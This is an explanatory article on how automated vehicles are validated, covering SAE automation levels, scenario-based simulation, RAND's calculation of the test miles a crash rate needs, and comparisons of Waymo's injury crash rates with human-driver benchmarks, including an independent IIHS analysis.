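# Validating automated vehicles with accident statistics and simulated scenarios

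## Two kinds of evidence and the terms they use

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that can drive itself for some or all of a trip. Before a company removes the human driver, and for as long as the vehicles stay on the road, the company and its regulators have to judge whether the vehicles are safe enough. Most of the evidence comes in two forms. Accident statistics give the number of crashes a fleet had over the miles it drove, usually alongside the figure for human drivers. Simulated scenarios show what the driving software does in a virtual traffic situation, often one rebuilt from a real crash. The two forms measure different quantities, which a simple sum connects.

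### The system and its limits

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. The standard defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that it excludes strategic work, such as choosing a destination.

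The standard has six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature helps with both. At both levels the person keeps watching and remains the driver. ADS begins at Level 3, where the system drives but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, because if something fails the system brings the vehicle to a safe state without help, for instance by pulling over. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but has no limits on where and when the system can drive. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is Level 4. The levels describe the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment.

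Writers do not always follow this usage. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) includes driver assistance in ADS, and *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) describes Level 2 as a kind of automated driving system. Anyone comparing two crash rates should check whether a human was supervising the vehicles in both cases.

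Level 3 and Level 4 systems operate only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they were designed for, such as particular road types, places, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The ODD limits every safety claim. A low crash rate on dry suburban streets is evidence only for those conditions, and applying it to snow or motorways requires further argument.

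Engineers also separate verification from validation. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes verification as checking whether the finished system meets its designers' requirements. Validation is the wider question of whether a system that meets those requirements is safe enough in actual use. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) points out that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains demands of both kinds. The regulation specifies a following distance, which a tester can measure. It also forbids the system to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, but someone has to work out which collisions those are before anyone can test for them.

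### From a crash to a rate

Crash statistics cover only recorded crashes, and which crashes are recorded depends on who records them. Police officers file reports on the crashes they attend, and a state agency collects those reports. Among the national databases in the United States, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System covers fatal crashes, and the Crash Report Sampling System samples police-reported crashes of all severities. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* observes that police crash records do not show whether an ADS was driving. Crash counts for automated fleets therefore usually come from other sources, mainly the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency under its Standing General Order.

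In a third-party liability insurance claim, someone other than the policyholder asks the insurer to pay for property damage or an injury. These claims include minor collisions that police did not attend but exclude crashes for which nobody thinks the insured driver is liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists them among the measures that researchers now use to compare automated and human driving.

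In-depth investigations are rarer and much more detailed. Trained investigators examine the vehicles, the scene and the injuries, and work out each party's speed and path before the impact. The US Crash Investigation Sampling System and the German In-Depth Accident Study collect cases in this way. Engineers need this detail to rebuild a crash in a simulator. However, researchers must weight the sample to represent the population it came from before they can use the number of cases to estimate how often crashes happen.

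A crash rate is a count divided by exposure, the amount of driving that produced it, usually measured in vehicle miles travelled. Twelve crashes in four million miles is a rate of three per million miles. It is easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles when comparing rates. If two people drive a million miles each and collide with each other once, there is one crash in two million miles, but each driver has had one crash in a million miles. A company's reports cover every crash involving one of its vehicles, so the comparable human rate is crashed vehicles per mile, which in this example is twice the number of crashes per mile.

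Mileage data can be as hard to find as crash data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* took its denominators from cumulative mileage disclosures and interpolated them to the period that the federal crash reports covered. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does without mileage by comparing the fraction of ADS crashes that are of a given type with the same fraction for human drivers. This allows it to include every company that files federal reports, but it can't support conclusions about rates. Rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes even when the fleet has fewer of them per mile.

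The human benchmark is the crash rate for human drivers against which a fleet's rate is compared. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* names driving environment, vehicle age and the definition of severity as reasons why national figures often make a bad benchmark. In an early comparison described in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), Banerjee and colleagues set 42 Californian collision reports from 2014–2016 against national crash data and concluded that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers per mile. That result is probably due in large part to differences in reporting, because California required testing companies to report minor contacts that people seldom report to the police. Underreporting of human crashes also distorts later comparisons, and a reliable rate for severe crashes requires a very large number of miles.

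### Looking back and looking ahead

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), a study by the robotaxi company Waymo, distinguishes retrospective from prospective studies. Retrospective studies observe how a system affected crashes after it came into wide use, while prospective studies estimate before deployment how many collisions and injuries it would prevent. Fleet crash rates are retrospective evidence, and simulation is the main source of prospective evidence.

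Safety researchers developed the prospective method for driver assistance features, such as electronic stability control and forward collision avoidance. In 2000, Najm and daSilva proposed splitting the estimate into how often a vehicle gets into a conflict and how well it escapes from one. A conflict is roughly a situation that ends in a crash, requires an evasive manoeuvre or brings road users dangerously close. Assistance features mostly improve the escape, because a person does the ordinary driving that leads up to a conflict. An ADS does that driving too, so its following distance and speed on an uneventful street affect how many conflicts it gets into. A study that starts each simulation a second before impact does not capture this effect.

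### One cut-in at three levels

To run a simulation, engineers need a description of what happens in it. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions, in which a scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is how a sequence of scenes develops over time. Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of detail for scenarios that the field has widely adopted. One example of a scenario is a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in ahead of the automated vehicle.

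The functional scenario for a cut-in is a sentence that experts can discuss: on a straight, dry motorway, a slower car moves from the neighbouring lane into the automated vehicle's lane, a short distance ahead.

The logical scenario replaces the words with variables and ranges. The automated vehicle travels at 25 to 35 metres per second and the other car at 20 to 30. The gap between them is 5 to 60 metres as the other car enters the lane, and the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds. Engineers may also give each range a probability distribution and add conditions that relate the variables, such as requiring the car cutting in to be the slower one.

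A concrete scenario has one value for each variable. For example, the automated vehicle travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and the other car at a steady 25 (56 mph), with a gap of 20 metres and a lane change of 3 seconds. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so without braking the vehicles touch after four seconds. If the ADS starts to brake after one second, 15 metres remain. The required braking is the closing speed squared divided by twice the remaining distance, or about 0.8 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. If the gap is 7 metres and nothing else changes, only 2 metres remain after one second, and the required braking rises above 6 metres per second squared, not far from an emergency stop. With a gap of 5 metres, the vehicles touch just as the braking begins.

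All three are the same logical scenario, so a claim that a system "passed the cut-in scenario" means very little without the values. Continuous ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so testers have to pick representative values or draw them at random from the distributions. A scenario becomes a test case once it has pass/fail criteria, a definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the relevant international standard. Analysts can also work in the opposite direction, identifying concrete scenarios in a recorded drive and assigning each to a logical one, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes.

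Neurohr and colleagues noticed that the original definition leaves unclear whether a concrete scenario fixes every moment or only the start. A recording of a past drive contains the whole course of events, but a test scenario cannot, because the ADS has yet to respond. Testers instead fix the starting scene and the models that govern the other road users, and the remaining events unfold when the test runs.

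### Playback, closed loop and simulated sensors

In playback, engineers feed the ADS a recording, such as the camera images from a drive on which another car cut in. If the ADS commands braking, the next image still shows the original vehicle's gap to that car. Playback can show whether the ADS detected the car and how it first responded, but after that the recording no longer matches what the ADS's commands would have caused. In closed-loop simulation, the commands move a virtual vehicle and change what the ADS receives next, so braking widens the gap. The choice of method affects results. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which offline and online evaluations differed on which inputs cause failures.

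Even when a simulation runs the ADS in a closed loop, the behavior of other road users must be specified separately. If the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths, one of them may drive through an automated vehicle that brakes earlier than the original driver did. If they react, a model of human driving determines their reactions, so the outcome depends on how good that model is.

A simulator can give the planning software a ready-made list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, which assumes that perception works. In sensor simulation, it instead generates camera images and laser returns, and the perception software has to detect the car that is cutting in. Either kind of input can be used in closed loop. Engineers can also include real equipment, even a physical car that responds to virtual traffic. Every such set-up differs from real driving in some way, and researchers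 call the difference the reality gap.

### The sum that connects them

Sort everything that can lead to a crash into scenario types, with no overlaps and nothing left out. Then:

crash rate = the sum, over all scenario types, of (encounters per mile) × (probability of a crash in that encounter)

Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a version that adds a factor for the consequences of each crash, which turns the rate into a measure of risk. The example below uses the version without that factor, with two scenario types and invented numbers.

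| Scenario type | Encounters per million miles | Probability of a crash in an encounter | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| Total | | | 3 |

Accident statistics measure the left side of the equation, the total of 3 crashes per million miles, for driving that has already happened. They include crashes of types that nobody had thought of. But if the fleet moves to a city centre where pedestrians step out five times as often, the same software will have 10 pedestrian crashes per million miles and 11 crashes in all. No one could have predicted that increase from the old total alone. If an update instead halves the probability of hitting a pedestrian who steps out, the rate should fall from 3 to 2, but no one could predict that from the old total either.

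Simulation can address both cases because it estimates the crash probabilities for software that has not yet driven in the new place, but the encounter rates have to come from records of real driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure in this second sense, as the expected number of encounters with a type of scenario per hour. To count these encounters, its method tags activities such as braking and lane changes in driving data and searches for the combination of tags that marks the scenario. Dividing the hourly rate by the average speed gives encounters per mile.

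The crash probability also needs outside data because it is an average over all the concrete scenarios of a type. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) calls for the probability of each concrete scenario within its type, approximating real-world proportions. Suppose one cut-in in a thousand leaves less than 7 metres, and the ADS crashes in one in a hundred of those and in no others. The crash probability is then 1 in 100,000, as in the table. An engineer who simulated only the close cut-ins would get a crash probability a thousand times higher.

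Testers can simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur in real driving, then weight each result to correct for this, a method called importance sampling. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to a model of lane changes built from a large database of ordinary driving. Estimating the crash rate, for lane changes only, took about 4,000 simulated miles, while simulation without importance sampling would have taken about 47 million.

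Even with an excellent simulator, the right side of the equation has two weaknesses. It omits injuries from any scenario type missing from the list, and its encounter rates depend partly on how the vehicle drives. A cautious ADS that leaves long gaps may face more cut-ins, though gentler ones, and an ADS that brakes without cause creates rear-end conflicts at a rate that data from human driving would not predict.

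### Where both enter a safety case

A company brings its evidence together in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for market introduction. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, for a specific requirement the safety case should contain the complete table of tests and results and explain how well the tests cover the ODD. For a general requirement, such as avoiding foreseeable collisions, it needs an argument supported by numbers. Simulation results can be used for both kinds of requirement, but only if the company also shows that its simulation tools are valid. Before the safety case is made, records of human crashes help to choose the scenarios and set the standard to meet. Once the vehicles are on the road, their own crash records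 are used to check the argument. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they rest on a safety case of this kind. The text put to the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), also requires monitoring and reporting after deployment.

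## RAND's calculation of the miles a crash rate needs

By the end of 2015 Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, none fatal. That was too little driving to compare their injury and death rates with those of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving would be enough.

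Kalra and Paddock based their human benchmark on US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles. These rates cover every kind of motor vehicle on every kind of road, because they had in mind a car that could drive anywhere. Leaving out motorcycles, which have a far higher death rate, would lower the benchmark and so lengthen the test.

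RAND's calculation covers three tasks, where a "failure" is whichever event the tester counts. The easiest is to show that a fleet with no failures has a failure rate below the benchmark. The next is to estimate a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, and the hardest is to show that the rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

### A record with no failures

Suppose a fleet's death rate is r per mile, the same on every mile, and what happens on one mile has no bearing on any other. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r. Over n miles it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is practically e^(−rn). The tester wants a distance so long that a fleet no better than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

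miles = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would seldom drive 275 million miles without a death, not that a fleet with such a record has a 95% probability of being safer than people. Safer fleets can also fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one that is ten times safer than human drivers fails about a quarter of the time.

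The distance depends only on the benchmark rate, so a fleet needs fewer miles to test a more common outcome. Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 14 million miles, roughly a nineteenth of the distance needed for deaths alone. For reported injuries of any severity, the distance is 3.9 million miles.

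A fleet's injury rate is some evidence about its death rate, but how much depends on which injuries the automated system prevents. In the 2013 figures there were about 71 reported injuries for every death, but that ratio is for human drivers, so an automated fleet with half the injuries would not necessarily have half the deaths. A system that prevented thousands of low-speed collisions but no high-speed ones would have a much better injury rate and nearly the same death rate.

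### One death, and modest improvements

If one person dies during the test, the tester has to calculate the chance that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have at most one death. If m is that death rate times the distance driven, the chance is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74. The required distance therefore rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

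Even that is slightly too lenient for a company that planned to drive 275 million miles and extends the test only because a death occurred. The company then has two chances to pass, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass on one of them about 7.6% of the time. Passing therefore no longer gives 95% confidence that the fleet is safer.

Estimating a rate takes much longer, because the precision depends on how many failures the tester has seen. A count of random events typically varies by about its square root. To estimate the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, the tester needs (1.96 / 0.2)² failures, or about 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

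Showing a modest improvement is even harder. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would have about 43. Chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is barely large enough for 95% confidence. Half the time, chance would make the gap too small to reach that confidence, so the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real improvement, is 50%. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

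Smaller improvements take more miles to demonstrate, because the distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 215 billion miles to show a 5% improvement in the death rate. Even a fleet that halved the death rate would need more than a billion miles to show it.

The table gives the distances for all three tasks. The serious-injury figures come from applying Kalra and Paddock's formulas to Waymo's benchmark, and the other figures are Kalra and Paddock's own.

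| Task | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Serious-injury crashes (21) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures seen, 95% confidence | 275 million | 14 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 457 million | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, 80% power | 11 billion | 589 million | 161 million | 65 million |

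Kalra and Paddock considered these figures optimistic because they treat the human rate as known exactly. That rate comes from a single year's count, which misses many injuries and crashes because nobody reported them. The rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Random error in the human count matters little. When Waymo held its own crashes and miles fixed and varied the number of human miles in the comparison, the confidence interval hardly changed above 100 million human miles. Underreporting and a mismatch between the roads in the two datasets are more serious because extra miles don't remove them.

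### Counting what was known before the road test

The calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the vehicle, but a real assessor always has some. A company will have simulated its system, tested it on tracks and designed backup systems before it removes the driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asked how much weight an assessor should give that work. The group, from Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London, includes Lorenzo Strigini, who has worked on such problems since the early 1990s.

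They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor assigns probabilities to the possible death rates before the test and revises them as the miles come in. The method usually needs a probability for every possible rate, and hardly anyone has grounds for so much detail. With few or no deaths in the data, the probabilities the assessor made up to fill the gaps can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having the assessor state only what the evidence supports. Of all the distributions that fit this statement, the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

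In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers and has no view about the other 10%. If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable assumption puts that 10% just above the human death rate, where a vehicle is too dangerous to accept but harder to detect than a more dangerous one. The odds that the vehicle is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so a test without deaths has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. The required distance is the natural logarithm of that factor divided by the difference between the human death rate and a rate a hundred times lower. This is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

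An assessor who is only 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9. Those odds have to grow 171-fold to reach 95% confidence, which takes 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million.

Prior evidence can cut the required driving by three quarters, but only if the assessor already has good reason to hold a very strong belief about the vehicle's safety. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. It is debatable whether that would justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. The advantage is also fragile, because a single death raises the 69 million miles given by their formula to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable interpretation of the assessor's belief is that a vehicle that met its goal would be almost perfect, and such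 a vehicle would be very unlikely to have a death on its record.

In this reply, Zhao and colleagues accept RAND's main point that road testing alone is inadequate evidence. Ladkin similarly wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, that RAND's questions and calculations are not out of date and that comparable calculations hold in a Bayesian framework. The Bayesian version shows how much of the final confidence comes from the driving and how much from the assessor's prior beliefs.

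### Constant risk and independent miles

Both calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk and that miles are independent of one another. Neither assumption is strictly true. Rain, darkness and busy junctions all change the risk.

The formula still works for a fleet that drives a stable mix of easy and hard miles, because deaths over a long distance occur much as they would if every mile carried the average risk. It stops working when the mix changes, such as when a fleet moves from the suburbs to a city centre.

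Clustering is a more serious problem because all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so one fault, or one unusual event such as a power cut, may lead to several crashes at once. If deaths always came in pairs, a fleet with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would have a fatal event half as often, and it would have to drive 550 million miles without a death for the same confidence. Zhao and colleagues regard the independent-mile model as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but they left the effect of correlated failures to later work.

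Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, concedes that the calculation's assumptions are normally wrong but defends it as a best case, in which all past driving is relevant to the future. If a company has driven too few miles to support a safety claim even under these assumptions, the claim is too optimistic. This argument seems right for a company that wants to claim a low death rate from a short record. It does not cover a fleet whose software has steadily improved, because the average over its whole history may make the current version look worse than it is.

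### Software that changes during the test

Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles takes 69 weeks, about sixteen months, and the software changes during that time. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this problem in the same mailing-list discussion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warned that any software update or change in where the vehicles operate may invalidate the earlier experience.

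Suppose the company replaced its software every week. Each release would drive 4 million miles, just enough for a record with no reported injuries to provide useful evidence about its injury rate. The same test for serious injuries would take three and a half weeks. A week would be far too short to assess the death rate, because a release with ten times the human rate would still have a 65% chance of finishing the week without a death.

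Zhao and colleagues calculated how far an old version's miles can count towards a new version. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version had met a very demanding goal, but has only 80% confidence that the new one is no worse than the old. The old version's miles do nothing to reduce the remaining doubt about the new one.

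A falling failure rate does not make up for a shortage of test miles. Many companies can point to a declining rate of disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over from the system. Zhao and colleagues object that the rate can improve overall even if some updates make the system worse. The prediction has to be about the latest release, and the trend contains no data on that release.

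Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' systems when measuring the benefit of automatic emergency braking. This is a good defence for a question about the past, because the pooled rate is the fleet's actual average across releases.

Using the pooled rate to predict how the next release will behave requires a further argument. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman sketched one he thought might be credible. If a fleet has had dozens of mishaps while its software kept changing, its record reflects both the software and the company's process for making and checking changes, which also produces the next release.

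That argument is reasonable when the record spans many releases and the company has evidence, from simulation and regression tests, that each was no worse than the one before. The roads and hardware should also be similar throughout, and the rates of common outcomes, such as minor injuries, should hold steady from one period to the next. The argument is weak after a large change, such as new sensors, a rewritten planner or a first winter with snow. The company should then count the new miles separately, at least until the results are consistent with the earlier ones. Waymo leaves motorways out of its published comparison because it has driven few miles on them.

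### What large fleets have changed

Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles. That is no longer true for injuries. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year, nearly ten times as many as the paper's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars. Showing a 20% improvement in reported injuries now takes about nine months, while the hypothetical fleet would have needed more than seven years. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The differences it reports are far larger than 20%, so they are much easier to detect.

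Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. At its 2026 pace, driving the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would take more than fifty years. It would take less time if the improvement were larger or the fleet grew. On the podcast, Koopman estimated that it would take about a billion miles to learn how the death rate turns out. That is nearly five years of driving at the 2026 pace, and the software would change during that time.

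Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected to the size of the imagined fleet. He called the 400-year figure silly on the mailing list because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could justify mass operation before it began, and 100,000 driverless cars on public roads are already mass operation. He compared the problem with certifying an airliner. Most types have proved safe, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be safe before anyone has flown on it as a passenger.

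However many miles Waymo has driven, a company preparing its first driverless service still can't measure its vehicles' death rate by test-driving, and it will struggle to measure their serious-injury rate. Kalra and Paddock recommended that developers add simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and that regulators write rules they can revise as evidence arrives. They warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

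## Waymo's crash rates compared with those of human drivers

Waymo now has enough driverless miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. It publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

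Waymo counts the crashes its cars had on those miles, regardless of fault, and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars had 3. The other counts in the table come from the same calculation.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
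|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges account for chance in Waymo's own count but not for error in the human benchmark. For serious injuries, Waymo's count of 3 is compatible with a true average of up to about 8.8 crashes, so the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the difference.

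The count of 3 may be slightly low. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report records a death or an "incapacitating" injury, and it requests police reports only for crashes that it told the government were serious or fatal. If Waymo reported an injury as moderate but police recorded it as incapacitating, the crash would not be in the count. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived by publication. Two additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

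### From federal reports to a human benchmark

Waymo takes its crash counts from its reports under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of it. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact, however slight. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

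Waymo counts only the crashes in these reports in which its car had no human driver, was not legally parked and made contact with something. Police databases also leave out parked cars and cars that made no contact, so those two exclusions apply to both Waymo and human drivers. However, the contact requirement excludes any crash that a Waymo helped to cause without being hit, such as one between two cars swerving around it. A crash in which a car runs into a stopped Waymo does count.

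Deciding which crashes caused an injury also takes some judgement. At first Waymo relied on the severity field in its federal reports, so it left out crashes where someone reported an injury of unknown severity. In October 2024 it began reading the written accounts too, which added several crashes to its injury count. Waymo (2025) credits two outside readers of the data, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes it made that month.

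Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and vehicle miles in state records for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes motorways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match a fleet's records.

The crash rate for human drivers depends heavily on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles were compared with the human rate of crashes, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash roughly 75% more often.

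A county average would still be a poor match for a taxi service, whose passengers mostly want to travel in the busier parts of a city. Waymo therefore divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human rates by where its own cars drive:

benchmark = the sum, over all cells, of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell) × (human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does half its driving in the centre, its benchmark is 4, the average for human drivers with the same split. The method had a smaller effect when Waymo introduced it in 2024, raising the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes. The adjustment is reasonable, but it favours Waymo and depends on good estimates of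 how much people drive in each small area.

The last step corrects for underreporting. A study for NHTSA by Blincoe and colleagues (2023) estimated that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Correcting for this means dividing the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo applies this correction to the benchmark for crashes with any reported injury. It makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly too favourable to human drivers.

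Without the correction for underreporting, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Also removing the location weighting, using the 29% figure from 2024, still leaves a reduction of roughly 66%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location, so a national estimate may not fit its cities.

Waymo's page gives two underreporting rates for crashes with property damage only, 60% in one passage and 69.7% in another, and attributes both to Blincoe and colleagues. The higher figure may be a misprint of 59.7%, which would round to 60%. The difference matters because correcting for underreporting means multiplying the police count by 2.5 if the rate is 60% and by 3.3 if it is 69.7%.

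Neither rate affects Waymo's main results. In Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) found the property-damage comparison inconclusive because they could not construct a matching human benchmark. The comparison became harder in June 2025, when companies stopped having to report an injury-free crash with damage of $1,000 or less unless it involved a single vehicle or the automated car struck something. No database of human drivers' crashes uses that rule, so Waymo stopped making the comparison.

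### An independent count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for underreporting, the paper left the police records of human drivers' crashes unchanged and removed the automated-vehicle crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

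The analysis started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents across all companies. Of these, 736 remained after excluding incidents that happened off public roads, that happened with the automation disengaged, or that weren't real crashes, such as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car.

For each of these, the researchers read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They considered the type of impact, the damage, the injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, and they judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled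 the remaining cases by discussion.

The comparison included 80 crashes judged reportable and another 79 judged possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers left out. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 that were clearly reportable would make it 88% lower. The first comparison is unfair because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to the police. Still, the 68% figure depends on judgements about short and often partly redacted accounts that the companies wrote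 themselves.

Those judgements would have to be badly wrong to account for the whole difference. Los Angeles makes up 41% of the human miles in the study but only 10% of Waymo's, so a fairer comparison weights each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. On that basis, human drivers would have had about 192 reportable crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The gap would close only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 128 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that they considered too minor.

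They also checked their decisions against the federal data on police involvement. The data showed some police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of those they had judged possibly reportable and 16% of those they had rejected. This suggests that they sorted the crashes sensibly and, if anything, counted too many against Waymo.

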